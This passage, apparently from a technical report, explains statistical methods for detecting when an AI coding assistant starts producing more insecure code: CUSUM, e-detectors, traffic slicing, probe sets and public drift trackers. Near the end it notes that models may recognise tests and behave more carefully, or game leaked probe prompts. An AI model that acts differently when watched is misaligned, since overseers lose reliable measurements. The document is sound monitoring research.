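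A baseline estimate can easily be off by half a percentage point. When the true rate is 2%, an estimate from a reference period of 3,000 outputs has a standard error of a quarter of a point, so the usual 95% margin is about half a point either way. Narrowing that margin to a tenth of a point takes about 78,000 outputs. Even then, a true baseline of 2.1% would cut the ARL to about 56,000. A small company can't collect that many outputs before the next model version arrives, and if a provider can, the baseline will often have moved in the meantime. An operator should therefore treat a calculated ARL as a rough figure and check it against the false alarms that actually occur.

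### E-detectors

A newer family of methods guarantees the ARL without an exact model of the data. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023), in *E-detectors*, define an e-detector as a running total $M_n$ that is never negative and satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[M_\tau] \le \mathbb{E}[\tau]$$

for every stopping time $\tau$ while nothing has changed. In other words, wherever one stops, the total is on average no larger than the number of outputs so far. If the monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches 100,000, its ARL must be at least 100,000.

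One such total is the combined wealth of a group of imaginary gamblers. Before each output, a new gambler arrives with one dollar and starts betting that the assistant's outputs are insecure more than 2% of the time. Every gambler's money doubles when an output is insecure and shrinks by about 2% when it is secure. The bet is fair if the rate is exactly 2%, and the gamblers lose on average if it is lower. Since $n$ gamblers have brought in $n$ dollars after $n$ outputs, their combined wealth is at most $n$ dollars on average while the rate stays at or below 2%. It tends to grow exponentially once the rate exceeds 2.9%, the same rate at which the sum in CUSUM starts to rise.

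For pass-or-fail results, this combined wealth is the Shiryaev-Roberts statistic from the previous section. The e-detector argument shows that its guarantee holds under much weaker assumptions than those of the classical theory. The outputs needn't be independent or have the same chance of being insecure, as long as that chance is at most 2% for each output given everything before it.

That condition still fails when an agent copies unsafe code within one project and produces a cluster of insecure outputs. The operator can raise the ceiling to cover such clusters, but the monitor then misses increases that stay below the new ceiling.

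The method also works for scores other than 0 and 1, such as a severity rating from 0 to 10, if the operator knows the range of the scores. Shin and colleagues demonstrate this on the point difference in each Cleveland Cavaliers basketball game from 2010 to 2018, assuming only that it never exceeded 80 and that the team's average was initially −1 or lower. With an ARL of at least 1,000 games, the detector flagged the team's improvement during the 2014–15 season, the first after LeBron James returned.

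The guarantee adds a delay that depends on the form of the detector. In the running example, the gamblers' combined wealth takes about 800 outputs to reach 100,000 after the rate doubles, compared with about 700 for a CUSUM with a precisely calculated threshold. A CUSUM-style e-detector with the same guarantee follows only the most successful gambler and needs about 1,300. If the model were right, this e-detector's true ARL would be around 16 million, far more than the operator asked for. An operator who doesn't know the new rate can divide the money equally among five bets designed for different rates. If one of the bets fits the new rate, this adds at most $\ln(5)/0.0079$ outputs to the delay, or about 200.

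An e-detector also rules out the uneven false alarms that an ARL can hide. Ramdas shows that with a threshold of $b$, the chance of a false alarm within the first $t$ outputs is at most $t/b$. The bound holds even when nobody knows in advance how long monitoring will last:

$$P(\text{false alarm by time } \sigma) \le \frac{\mathbb{E}[\sigma]}{b}$$

For example, $\sigma$ could be the moment when a new harness version replaces the current one. If versions last 3,000 outputs on average and $b$ is 100,000, the chance of a false alarm during any one version is at most 3%. Ramdas also proves the converse, that every rule with this property is equivalent to an e-detector with a threshold. Controlling only the ARL gives a much weaker guarantee, as the coin-tossing rule shows.

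*A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (Ramdas, November 2026) covers which changes can be detected at all. It assumes independent observations and requires a detector to meet both the ARL target and the bound $t/b$. A change is then detectable, with a delay that grows only with the logarithm of the ARL, if some event in a fixed number of observations is more likely after the change than under any permitted baseline. A list of such events can cover different kinds of change. A rise in insecure code easily meets this condition, because "this output is insecure" is such an event. The paper also gives a case in which the observations carry no information in the relevant sense, yet a rule meets its ARL target with a worst-case delay of at most two observations. A short delay at a high ARL therefore does not always show that a detector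 has found anything in the data.

All these guarantees require a ceiling on the baseline rate. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, remove this requirement by running a separate e-detector for every possible constant baseline and raising an alarm only when all of them exceed the threshold. An alarm then means that no constant rate explains the data well. The ARL guarantee and the bound $t/b$ still hold. But the method has to estimate the baseline from the stream, and their results on delay require a long stable stretch before the change. It also can't detect that an assistant was already impaired when monitoring began.

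A stricter version limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, for example to 1%. Its detection delay grows with the logarithm of the time the monitor has been running. It may also never detect a real change, because a long enough stretch at the new rate looks the same as a stream that always had that rate.

### Theory and practice in detecting hallucinations

Itkin measured how much longer real detectors take than the theoretical delay, using factual errors in text instead of insecure code. The detector reads a language model's answer one token at a time and should raise an alarm soon after the start of a hallucination, which is a passage that the model made up. Itkin used 2,700 answers from RAGTruth, a collection in which people had marked the hallucinations, and computed 33 measurements for each token, such as the probability that the model gave it.

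At an ARL of 100 tokens, meaning one false alarm every 100 tokens on average, the first-order law gives a delay of about 1.3 tokens, because the measurements carry an estimated 3.5 units of information per token. The best detectors, which use a small neural network to turn the measurements into a running score, caught fewer than a third of the hallucinations and took 11 to 13 tokens to catch those. When Itkin counted each miss as a delay lasting to the end of the answer, the average delay rose to between 56 and 66 tokens. The false-alarm limit was also loose. A typical answer has about 120 tokens, so an ARL of 100 allows roughly one false alarm per correct answer.

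Itkin calls the 1.3 tokens a floor, but that figure, like the 1,450 outputs in the running example, comes from a law that is exact only for a very high ARL. It also depends on how the information is estimated, and another method gave 1.6 tokens. Neither uncertainty is large enough to explain the almost tenfold gap.

Most of the gap arises because the network compresses 33 measurements into one score per token, which carries only 0.78 of the 3.5 units of information. This loss alone raises the predicted delay to 5.9 tokens. Itkin attributes the remaining factor of two to strong correlation between neighbouring scores, which the formula assumes are independent. Recalibrating the score didn't help. Adding a measurement that carried new information didn't help either, because the network didn't use it.

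How the detector accumulates evidence mattered less than how it scores single tokens. A simple linear score without accumulation had a detection delay of 31 tokens. A better score for single tokens cut the delay by 13 tokens, and adding a CUSUM cut it by another four or five. The same probably holds for insecure code, where the choice between CodeQL and a perfect scanner changes the delay far more than the choice between CUSUM and its alternatives.

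The hallucination task is harder in one respect, because an invented passage lasts about 11 tokens on average. Many end before the detector raises an alarm, and a detector that misses the beginning gets little more evidence. A bad model version keeps producing insecure code until someone replaces it, so the evidence against it keeps growing.

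## What happens when flaws are rare, or only part of the traffic is affected?

Evidence of a bad update can build up very slowly. The delay of about 700 outputs in the running example assumes that 2% of normal outputs are insecure, that the scanner makes no mistakes, and that the rate doubles for every user. If any of these assumptions is wrong, each output provides less evidence of the change.

### Rare flaws

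An operator may want to monitor one serious weakness, such as code that lets an attacker run commands on a server. Suppose this weakness appears in 0.02% of outputs, or one in 5,000, and the rate then doubles to 0.04%. The information per output is 0.000077, about a hundredth of its value in the running example.

The operator would probably want a longer ARL as well. At a baseline of 2%, an ARL of 100,000 outputs means one false alarm for every 2,000 insecure outputs. Keeping the same ratio at a baseline of 0.02% requires an ARL of 10 million outputs, and a CUSUM then needs about 70,000 outputs to detect the doubling. About 28 insecure outputs arrive between the change and the alarm in both cases, but they take a hundred times as long to arrive at the lower baseline.

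| Outputs scanned per day | Delay, 2% to 4% | Delay, 0.02% to 0.04% | Time between false alarms for the rare flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 weeks | almost 4 years | 550 years |
| 1,000 | 17 hours | 10 weeks | 27 years |
| 10,000 | 1.7 hours | 1 week | 2.7 years |
| 1,000,000 | 1 minute | 1.7 hours | 10 days |

The smallest company does not need its false alarms to be 550 years apart. If it accepts an ARL of 100,000 outputs, or five and a half years, the delay falls to about 18,000 outputs. That is still almost a year, and the provider will probably have replaced the model several times by then.

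### Why false flags do the most harm

These figures still assume a perfect scanner. The scanner from the earlier example, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 95%, cuts the information per output from 0.0079 to 0.0017. For small changes, a simple approximation shows where the information goes:

$$I \approx \frac{(\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1)^2 \times (\text{true change})^2}{2 \times \text{observed rate} \times (1 - \text{observed rate})}$$

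The numerator is the square of the change in the observed rate, and the denominator reflects how much that rate varies by chance. When flaws are rare, nearly all flags are false, so the observed rate is close to 1 − specificity. Halving the number of false flags then roughly doubles the information, while raising the sensitivity from 80% to 100% increases the numerator by only 60%.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Delay, 2% to 4% (ARL 100,000) | Delay, 0.02% to 0.04% (ARL 10 million) |
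|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95% | 2,400 | 3,400,000 |
| 100% | 95% | 1,700 | 2,800,000 |
| 80% | 99.9% | 870 | 350,000 |
| 80% | 100% | 830 | 84,000 |
| 100% | 100% | 690 | 70,000 |

For the rare flaw, a scanner that catches every insecure output but wrongly flags 5% of secure code is nearly useless, while one that misses a fifth of the flaws but never flags secure code is almost as good as a perfect one. In a million outputs with a flaw rate of 0.02%, a scanner that catches 80% of flaws and wrongly flags 5% of secure code would flag 160 insecure outputs and about 50,000 secure ones. Intrusion detection systems, which look for signs of an attack on a computer network, have the same problem. Axelsson (1999) argued in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* that false alarms limit these systems because real intrusions are so rare among the events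 they examine.

Correcting the observed rate for the scanner's errors doesn't recover the lost information. *A New p-Control Chart with Measurement Error Correction* (Chen and Yang, 2022) applies the correction to an EWMA chart for factory inspections. In its simulations, however, the corrected chart detects a rise about as quickly as a chart based on error-free inspections, and more quickly than an uncorrected one.

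The correction can't speed up detection at equal ARLs. It subtracts one constant from the observed rate and divides by another, so it rescales the points and the limit together and leaves the moment of the alarm unchanged. Chen and Yang's limits suggest that the two charts didn't have equal ARLs. In one setting, 5% of items are defective and inspectors judge 95% of items correctly, so the defect rate appears to be 9.5%. The limit is 2.36 standard deviations above the baseline on the uncorrected chart and only 1.65 on the corrected one, although both charts are supposed to have an ARL of 370 samples. On real inspection data, the corrected chart would be faster because its limit is closer to the baseline, which would also cause more false alarms.

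### A rise in part of the traffic

In the worst hour of Anthropic's routing fault in August 2025, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. If a fault of that extent doubled the rate of insecure code in the affected requests, the overall rate would become

$$0.84 \times 2\% + 0.16 \times 4\% = 2.32\%$$

The overall rate of 2.32% is below the 2.9% at which the sum in the running example starts to rise, so the example's CUSUM would take roughly 20,000 outputs to raise an alarm. A CUSUM retuned for a rise to 2.32% would take about 9,500. One that monitored only the affected slice would need 690 outputs from that slice, which arrive within about 4,300 outputs of total traffic.

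The operator doesn't know in advance which slice a fault will hit, so the comparison assumes that every slice is monitored. Monitors on six slices of about this size, each with an ARL of 100,000 of its own slice's outputs, together produce an average of one false alarm per 100,000 outputs of total traffic. The overall monitor has the same false alarm rate but takes more than twice as long to detect the fault.

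The retuned monitor also needs a very accurate baseline. A reference period of 3,000 outputs measures the flaw rate with a margin of error of about half a percentage point, which is more than the whole rise from 2% to 2.32%. The doubling within the slice is much larger than that margin, but a slice with 16% of the traffic takes about six times as long to produce 3,000 outputs.

Splitting the traffic helps even more when the fault is smaller. For its first weeks, the routing fault affected 0.8% of requests. If the flaw rate doubled in those requests, the overall rate would rise from 2% to 2.016%. With an ARL of 10 million outputs, an overall monitor would need about 2.1 million outputs to detect this, even if the operator knew the baseline to within a hundredth of a percentage point. Monitors on 125 equal slices, with the same combined false-alarm rate, would need about 160,000 outputs in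 total. At a million outputs a day, detection would take about four hours instead of two days.

Slicing the traffic helps only if the affected requests are concentrated in some of the slices. Slicing by programming language would not have isolated the routing fault, because each language would have contained roughly the same share of misrouted requests. The operator would have needed to record which server answered each request, which a provider can do but a customer usually can't. Slicing by language would be more useful if a new model version had become worse only at Java.

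### Monitoring many slices at once

Ten languages and ten harness versions make 100 slices to monitor. If each slice has 1,000 outputs a day and an ARL of 100,000 outputs, each produces a false alarm every 100 days on average, and together they produce one a day. Making each slice's ARL 100 times longer brings the combined rate back to one every 100 days. Because delay grows with the logarithm of the ARL, the delay in detecting a doubled flaw rate less than doubles, from 690 to about 1,270 outputs of the affected slice.

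*Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* (Dandapanthula and Ramdas, 2025) describes a method that lowers the threshold for each slice when several change together. It keeps an e-detector for each slice, ranks the slices by their running totals, and reports the largest group whose members all meet the threshold for a group of that size. With 100 slices and one of the paper's settings, a slice needs a total of 800,000 to be reported alone, 80,000 in a group of ten, and 16,000 in a group of fifty.

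This rule limits the share of reported slices in which nothing has changed. Dandapanthula and Ramdas prove that the limit can't hold forever, because any monitor with a finite ARL eventually raises an alarm when nothing has changed, and every slice in that report is wrong. They therefore let the permitted share grow with the expected length of monitoring. An operator who plans to review the monitor after 400 rounds and accepts a 5% share of false reports sets the level to 0.05/400. The slices can overlap and needn't be independent, as long as each e-detector stays valid given what has happened in all the other slices.

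Dandapanthula and Ramdas tested the method on 100 simulated streams, each producing one measurement per round for 400 rounds. In some streams, the average rose by half a standard deviation at round 101. The table compares their method with separate charts that are not adjusted for the number of streams, and with charts that all use the strictest threshold of 800,000.

| Method | Runs with a false alarm when nothing changed | Rounds to identify 80% of 10 changed streams | Rounds to identify 80% of 50 changed streams |
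|---|---|---|---|
| Separate charts, no adjustment | 97% | 61 | 68 |
| Strictest threshold for every stream | 3% | 104 | 112 |
| Threshold that falls with the number reported | 3% | 85 | 77 |

The adjustment removed nearly all the false alarms but lengthened the detection delay by 13% to 38%. The numbers of rounds don't apply to insecure code, because the measurements followed a bell curve and the shift of half a standard deviation was much larger than a doubling of the flaw rate from 2% to 4%.

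An operator who only wants to know that something has changed can combine the evidence from all the streams instead. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) describes a method that adds up their CUSUMs and raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold. It works even if the streams change at different times. In Dandapanthula and Ramdas's comparison, combined monitors like this one usually raised an alarm sooner, particularly when many streams had changed. After an alarm, someone still has to find out which slices are affected.

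Adding up the evidence works less well when only one or two slices have changed, because the total also includes random variation from all the others. Chan (2015), in *Optimal sequential detection in multi-stream data*, derives how the shortest possible detection delay depends on the fraction of streams that change. Some methods suppress weak evidence from single streams, assuming it is probably noise. Halme and Koivunen simulated 100 streams in which 1, 25, 50 or all of them changed, keeping the total information the same. Methods that suppress weak evidence were fastest when a single stream changed, and lost their advantage as more streams changed. A new model version may affect all users and a server fault only a few, so an operator could reasonably run one combined monitor alongside the single-slice monitors and divide the allowed false alarms between them.

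Very small slices are of little use with any method. Butt (2026), in *Bernoulli CUSUM and Bayes-Optimal Detection Ceilings for Trust Fraud*, used CUSUM to look for dishonest traders on Bitcoin-OTC, a marketplace where traders rate one another. The median trader has only two ratings. Butt calculated that with two ratings per trader, a detector can reach an F1 score of at most 0.451 for one kind of fraudster, who behaves honestly most of the time. This score combines the share of fraudsters caught with the share of accusations that are correct, and a perfect detector scores 1. The limit isn't strict, because Butt derives it from the classifier that makes the fewest errors, which doesn't always have the highest F1 score. But a slice for each developer or project would have similarly little data.

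### Charts of the gaps between flaws

Factories and hospitals have dealt with rare events for decades. *A Review and perspective on surveillance of Bernoulli processes* (Szarka and Woodall, 2011) reports that ordinary charts of proportions, called p-charts, stop being useful when defects are very rare. If 0.02% of outputs are normally insecure and 100 are checked each day, a p-chart would show zero on 98% of days. Its usual limit would be 0.44%, so a single insecure output, which is 1% of that day's outputs, would raise an alarm.

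Another option is to chart the number of outputs from one insecure output to the next. This gap averages 5,000 outputs at a rate of 0.02% and 2,500 at 0.04%. The simplest such chart raises an alarm when a single gap is unusually short. It detects small rises very slowly because gaps vary widely by chance. For an ARL of 10 million outputs, the limit would have to be a gap of two or three outputs. After the rate doubles, only about one gap in a thousand is that short, so the alarm would take about 2.5 million outputs, compared with 70,000 for CUSUM.

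Some charts instead count the outputs until the second, third or later flaw. Saccucci and colleagues point out that published results make these charts look faster than they often are. If the rate rises after a long stretch without flaws, the first group of flaws only ends the long count, and the chart needs a second group to raise an alarm, which roughly doubles the delay. *Optimal control limits for cumulative count of conforming charts* reports that when inspectors make mistakes, the average time to an alarm on a chart of single gaps can at first increase as the process gets worse, even if the limits allow for those mistakes.

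The geometric CUSUM avoids the waste by adding up the evidence from successive gaps. When an insecure output arrives after a gap of $Y_j$ outputs, the sum changes to

$$G_j = \max(0,\; G_{j-1} + m - Y_j)$$

where $m$ is the gap at which the evidence favours neither rate. For a doubling from 0.02% to 0.04%, $m$ is about 3,470 outputs, so a gap of 1,000 adds 2,470 to the sum and a gap of 5,000 subtracts 1,530. The operator updates the sum only when a flaw turns up, about 28 times in the 70,000 outputs before the alarm. This is convenient if people keep the chart by hand. Bourke (2018), in *Choosing parameter values for a geometric CUSUM chart*, provides tables and methods for designing such charts for baselines as low as 0.01%.

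The geometric CUSUM is no faster than the Bernoulli CUSUM, the ordinary CUSUM for pass-or-fail results. Chang and Gan proved in 2001 that the two raise an alarm at exactly the same output if their settings and starting values match. Yet they concluded that the geometric version was more sensitive. In one of their comparisons, with a baseline of about 0.03%, the geometric version took 1,018 items to detect a rise, while the Bernoulli version took 1,514.

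The difference came from the starting value. A geometric CUSUM that starts at zero measures its first gap from the start of monitoring, as if a defective item had just appeared. To match it, a Bernoulli CUSUM would have to start at $1 - 1/m$, the amount that one defective item adds, instead of at zero. In 2012 Szarka and Woodall attributed the geometric version's good results to this head start. Saccucci and colleagues later confirmed with exact calculations that the advantage disappears when the starting values are equivalent. They also found errors in some of Chang and Gan's simulations. After a long normal period, both versions are back at zero, whatever their starting values.

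An automatic monitor can therefore use whichever of the two is more convenient. Both compare well with older methods for rare events. Sego, Woodall and Reynolds (2008), in *A comparison of surveillance methods for small incidence rates*, compared the Bernoulli CUSUM with the Sets method and two of its variants, which hospitals can use to look for an increase in birth defects. The CUSUM was better in nearly all cases once monitoring had been running for some time. At best, though, it makes full use of the flaws that the scanner finds, so a faster alarm requires more or better evidence.

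### A second check on flagged code

An operator can get better evidence by having a more accurate but more expensive judge review everything a cheap scanner flags. The judge might be a strong language model, an exploit test or a person. The monitor then counts only the flags the judge confirms. Since false flags do the most harm, even a judge that makes some mistakes can help a lot.

With the accuracy that Firouzi and Ghafari's labels imply, CodeQL needed about 16,500 outputs to detect a rise in insecure outputs from 2% to 4%. If a judge reviews the outputs CodeQL flags, and correctly identifies 90% of the insecure ones and 95% of the secure ones, the combination finds only 31% of insecure outputs, slightly fewer than CodeQL alone, but specificity rises from 89% to 99.45%. The delay falls to about 2,800 outputs, and the judge reviews fewer than one output in eight.

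This calculation assumes that the judge is as accurate on secure code that CodeQL has wrongly flagged as on other secure code. If the same patterns cause errors in both tools, so that the judge confirms half of CodeQL's false flags, the delay is about 10,500 outputs. The operator should therefore measure the judge's accuracy on flagged code rather than on code in general.

*An np-control chart for inspection errors and repeated classifications* (2011) describes a related remedy for factories, in which inspectors classify the same item several times to reduce the effect of their mistakes. Running CodeQL twice on the same file would not help, because it would produce the same errors. Asking a language model to classify the same code several times may help with random errors, but not with consistent ones.

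A second check can't recover flaws that the scanner missed. If a new model version starts writing a kind of flaw that CodeQL has no rule for, the judge will never see it. The judge should therefore also review a small random sample of unflagged outputs. That sample will usually be too small to give a quick alarm, but it can reveal a change in the scanner's sensitivity.

### Checking risky code first

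Insecure code tends to come from a small part of an assistant's work. In the test of Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5, six of the 48 tasks accounted for nearly all the insecure sessions. If an operator can identify such work in advance, for instance because the code handles passwords or builds database queries, it makes sense to do most of the checking there.

Suppose 5% of outputs are risky in this sense and contain all the instances of a rare flaw. An overall rate of 0.02% then means a rate of 0.4% among the risky outputs. With a perfect judge, a CUSUM would need about 3,500 risky outputs to detect a doubling, instead of 70,000 outputs of all kinds. A team that can review 100 outputs a day would wait five weeks instead of almost two years.

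If an operator can already check every output with a perfect scanner, scanning only the risky outputs reduces the work but doesn't speed up detection, because collecting 3,500 risky outputs still takes 70,000 outputs of total traffic. With an imperfect scanner, it also speeds up detection, because the scanner no longer produces false flags on harmless code. In the example with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity, the delay falls from 3.4 million outputs of total traffic to about 660,000.

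The operator can also shift checks between slices as evidence arrives. Halme and Koivunen describe a rule for a monitor that can check only one stream at a time. It stays with a stream until that stream's CUSUM returns to zero, then moves to the next. If the flaw rate doubled from 2% to 4% in one of 100 slices, this rule would take roughly 17,000 checks to raise an alarm, compared with 69,000 if the operator spread the checks evenly. Most of the 17,000 would go into finding the affected slice. In theory, the rule performs almost as well as checking every slice all the time, but only at an ARL so high that the search time hardly matters.

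The list of risky work reflects what the operator already knows, so it would miss a change that makes ordinary file handling unsafe. To catch such changes, some checks should go to randomly chosen outputs. The operator should also monitor risky and ordinary code separately. Otherwise, extra checks on risky code would raise the measured flaw rate even if the assistant hadn't changed.

### Commoner warning signs

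A last option is to monitor a more common pattern that tends to accompany the rare flaw. For example, database queries built by joining strings are far more common than queries an attacker can exploit, because the joined text often comes from a trusted source. If string-built queries appear in 2% of outputs and exploitable ones in 0.02%, and both rates double at the same time, a monitor with an ARL of 10 million would need about 1,300 outputs to detect the change by tracking string-built queries, compared with about 70,000 by tracking exploitable ones.

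The warning sign can be useful even if its rate less than doubles. If the rate rises from 2% to 2.2%, the monitor needs about 59,000 outputs to detect the change, slightly fewer than if it tracked the rare flaw directly. If the rise is smaller, tracking the flaw is faster. Detecting a rise from 2% to 2.2% also requires knowing the baseline to well within 0.2 percentage points.

The harder problem is that the warning sign may not rise and fall with the serious flaw. For example, Lunghi and colleagues found scanner warnings more often in DeepSeek's code than in Qwen's, although DeepSeek's code was safer. The operator should therefore treat an alarm from a warning sign as a reason to have people or a better judge examine recent code. The operator should also check from time to time that outputs with the sign contain the serious flaw more often than outputs without it.

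## Should a monitor watch real traffic or a fixed set of test prompts?

The delays calculated so far assume that the rate of insecure code rises only when the assistant gets worse. In live traffic, the rate also rises when users ask for riskier work. An operator can distinguish the two causes by sending the assistant the same test prompts repeatedly, adjusting the live rate for the mix of requests, or running an old and a new version side by side.

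### A fixed set of prompts

With a fixed set of test prompts, a lasting change in the results must come from the assistant or the scanner. The operator can also write an attack for each task in advance, as Santos de Moura and colleagues did for their 119 tasks. Running these attacks against the assistant's code avoids most of the false flags that slow down a monitor of live traffic.

With a fixed set, the operator can also choose prompts that often lead to insecure code. A rise from 2% to 4% roughly doubles the odds of an insecure output (the share of insecure outputs divided by the share of secure ones). If the odds double on every kind of task, prompts that normally yield insecure code 30% of the time would yield it 46% of the time. A CUSUM that averages 100,000 outputs between false alarms would need about 130 outputs to detect that rise, compared with 690 for the rise from 2% to 4%.

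Comparing the results prompt by prompt also makes a real rise easier to detect. Suppose an old version writes insecure code on 40 of 200 prompts and a new one on 52. If we treat these as two unrelated samples, two equally secure versions would produce a rise at least this large about 8% of the time. But suppose 16 prompts went from secure to insecure and only four went the other way. If the versions were equally secure, each of these 20 changes would be equally likely to go in either direction, and 16 or more would go from secure to insecure only 0.6% of the time.

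This is a one-sided form of McNemar's test (1947). Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, use it to check whether cheaper ways of running a model have made it less accurate. In a typical case, each version answers about half the questions correctly and their results differ on 10% of them. Ignoring the pairing then makes the standard error 2.2 times as large as it should be. With the paired test, a drop of 0.79 percentage points in the accuracy of a small Llama model was highly significant. The questions came from general benchmarks, but the method works for any pass-or-fail result.

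Since only prompts with changed results count, Kübler and colleagues recommend removing those whose results are unlikely to change. They cut one benchmark by almost half this way and kept most of the informative questions. This could be a mistake for a security monitor. Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 almost always wrote secure code on 42 of 48 tasks, so the rule would remove those tasks first. But the operator would want to know if a new version failed several of them.

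### Marginlab's tracker of Claude Code

The best-known public monitor of a coding assistant uses a fixed set of test prompts, though it measures whether Claude Code solves its tasks, not whether the code is secure. Marginlab, a group independent of the AI companies, runs Claude Code every day on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of programming problems from real projects. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, a single day's score has to change by 13.8 percentage points to be statistically significant. The threshold is 4.8 points for a week's 350 runs and 2.3 points for 1,400 runs.

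At the end of January 2026, the tracker reported a statistically significant fall, from a baseline of 58% to 54% over 655 runs. A commenter in a Hacker News discussion, which frontpage reproduces, pointed out that the calculation seemed to ignore the uncertainty of the baseline. If the baseline were exactly 58%, chance alone would produce a change this large about 4% of the time. If it were estimated from another 655 runs, the figure would be 14%. For the fall to remain significant at the usual 5% level, the baseline would have to come from about 5,400 runs, or more than 100 days of testing.

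However, these figures treat every run as a different task, and the tracker appears to repeat the same 50. Repeating tasks makes the score steadier, because it no longer varies with which tasks are chosen each day. How much steadier depends on how often two runs of the same task have different outcomes. In Ben Sghaier and colleagues' test of Qwen Code, this happened about 12% of the time.

| Baseline | Two runs of a task disagree | Standard error of the fall | Chance of a change this large if nothing changed |
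|---|---|---|---|
| Known exactly | 49% (as if tasks were new each time) | 1.9 points | 4% |
| Estimated from 655 runs | 49% (as if tasks were new each time) | 2.7 points | 14% |
| Estimated from 655 runs | 25% | 2.0 points | 4% |
| Estimated from 655 runs | 12% | 1.4 points | 0.4% |

Repeated checking weakens the result further. If a test with a 5% error rate is run on twelve separate months, the chance of at least one false alarm that year is 46%. To keep the yearly chance at 5%, each monthly test would need an error rate of about 0.4%, and only the last row of the table comes close. The tracker also tests daily and weekly scores, which makes a false alarm more likely still. The January fall is therefore weak evidence of a real decline unless Claude Code's results on these tasks are unusually repeatable.

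An engineer on the Claude Code team replied in the discussion that a harness fault was live from 26 to 28 January. The fault may have contributed to the month's four-point fall, but it probably doesn't explain all of it. A four-point fall over 655 runs means about 26 extra failures. If they all came from those three days, the score on those days must have dropped by about 17 points.

A co-author of SWE-bench, the original collection, suggested in the same discussion running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. Running them five times, for 1,500 runs, would cut the daily threshold to about 2.2 points. Marginlab estimated that its 50 tasks would cost $100 to $150 a day at the normal price of model access, so 1,500 runs would cost $3,000 to $4,500. Prompts that ask for a single function are much cheaper, but they don't test how an agent works in a large project.

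### A monitor that measured its own false alarms

The errors of a second public monitor are easier to see. AI Stupid Level's *How we test AI models and detect drift* describes a website, partly funded by subscriptions, that gives each model seven coding tasks every four hours, with seven attempts per task. A Page-Hinkley detector checks the results daily. This form of CUSUM compares each score with the average since the last reset, so the operator doesn't have to set a baseline in advance.

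The site simulated stable series of daily scores and added lasting drops of known size. The table shows the share of drops that the detector caught within 30 days and its median delay.

| Typical day-to-day variation | 3-point drop | 5-point drop | 10-point drop | False alarms per detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 points | 91%, 18 days | 100%, 8 days | 100%, 3 days | None in 44,000 days |
| 3 points | 88%, 15 days | 100%, 7 days | 100%, 3 days | One per 4,400 days |
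| 5 points | 84%, 11 days | 98%, 5 days | 99%, 2 days | One per 180 days |

More variation shortens the median delay because chance also pushes the sum towards the threshold, which also causes the extra false alarms. AI Stupid Level runs 75 detectors, covering coding, reasoning and tool use for 25 models. Together, they would raise a false alarm about every two months with variation of three points, and every two or three days with five. Tool-use scores vary the most, so it applies a stricter rule to them, which catches fewer than half of three-point drops within 30 days.

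AI Stupid Level's *AI drift detection & LLM degradation monitoring* reported no alarms from any of its 75 detectors on 8 November 2026. That makes a large, lasting drop in the tested skills unlikely, but the detectors generally miss drops of two points or less. The result also provides very little evidence about security, because a check for dangerous operations makes up 2% of the coding score and nearly every model passes it.

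AI Stupid Level's hourly check, which uses two short tasks, had no proper threshold. Until September 2026, it reported an incident whenever a model's 24-hour average fell by 10%, without testing whether chance could explain the fall. It also cut answers off at 500 tokens. The site has since retracted all 446 incidents that the check produced.

### What a probe set can miss

Test prompts can leak into the training data of new models. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* called SWE-bench Verified "increasingly contaminated" and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI later audited the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro and withdrew that recommendation (Hanks, *SWE-bench Pro*, 2026).

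Leaked test prompts don't cause a false alarm while the model stays the same, because its memory of the answers doesn't change. But if the next version has learned secure answers to those prompts, it can score better on them while writing less secure code in real use. AI Stupid Level says it keeps its tasks private because providers optimised their models for them when they were public.

A model may also recognise a test and behave more carefully than usual, a risk that Rao and colleagues raised about testing before release. A provider could recognise the account that sends the test prompts. An outside auditor can make both harder by using ordinary accounts and imitating real requests. Rewording the prompts also helps, but then results from different days are no longer strictly comparable.

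Even an undetected probe set covers only a small part of what users do. CrowdStrike's trigger words would have no effect on a set of prompts that never mentions them. Some faults also occur only in circumstances that a test doesn't reproduce. During the complaints about Claude Code in spring 2026, Marginlab's tracker at one point still showed "nominal". One fault that Anthropic later found occurred only in sessions resumed after an idle hour, so a tracker that starts each task in a new session would probably never have triggered it.

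### Audits that bet on a difference

Marginlab and AI Stupid Level compare average scores. An audit can also look for any change in the distribution of scores, even one that leaves the average the same. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2025) presents such an audit, which uses imaginary bets like those in the e-detectors described earlier.

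The auditor sends each prompt to the original model and the current one, and a scoring program rates both answers from 0 to 1. A small neural network, $\phi$, learns from earlier prompts which scores are more typical of the original. The bettor starts with one dollar, and after each prompt the wealth $W$ changes to

$$W_t = W_{t-1} \times \frac{1 + \phi(b_t) - \phi(b'_t)}{e^{\epsilon}}$$

where $b_t$ is the original model's score, $b'_t$ is the current model's score, and $\epsilon$ is the amount of change that the auditor is willing to tolerate. If the models behave alike, the bettor can't expect to gain. The audit reports a change when the wealth reaches $20, and the chance that it ever does so wrongly is at most 5%.

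For insecure code, the score could be 1 for an insecure output and 0 for a secure one. Suppose the network has learned to give secure outputs a value of 0.25 and insecure ones −0.25, and the auditor tolerates no change. The wealth is then multiplied by 1.5 when only the current model's output is insecure and by 0.5 when only the original model's is. It stays the same when both outputs are secure or both are insecure, so only prompts with different results matter, as in McNemar's test. If eight prompts went from secure to insecure outputs and none went the other way, the wealth would rise to about $26 and trigger the alarm.

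Richter and colleagues tested the audit on toxic language. They fine-tuned three small open-weight models to remove their safety training and saved ten versions of each along the way. In almost 80% of trials, the audit detected even the Llama versions closest to the original within 2,000 prompts, and it needed fewer prompts to detect larger changes. When nothing had changed, it raised false alarms in fewer than 5% of trials.

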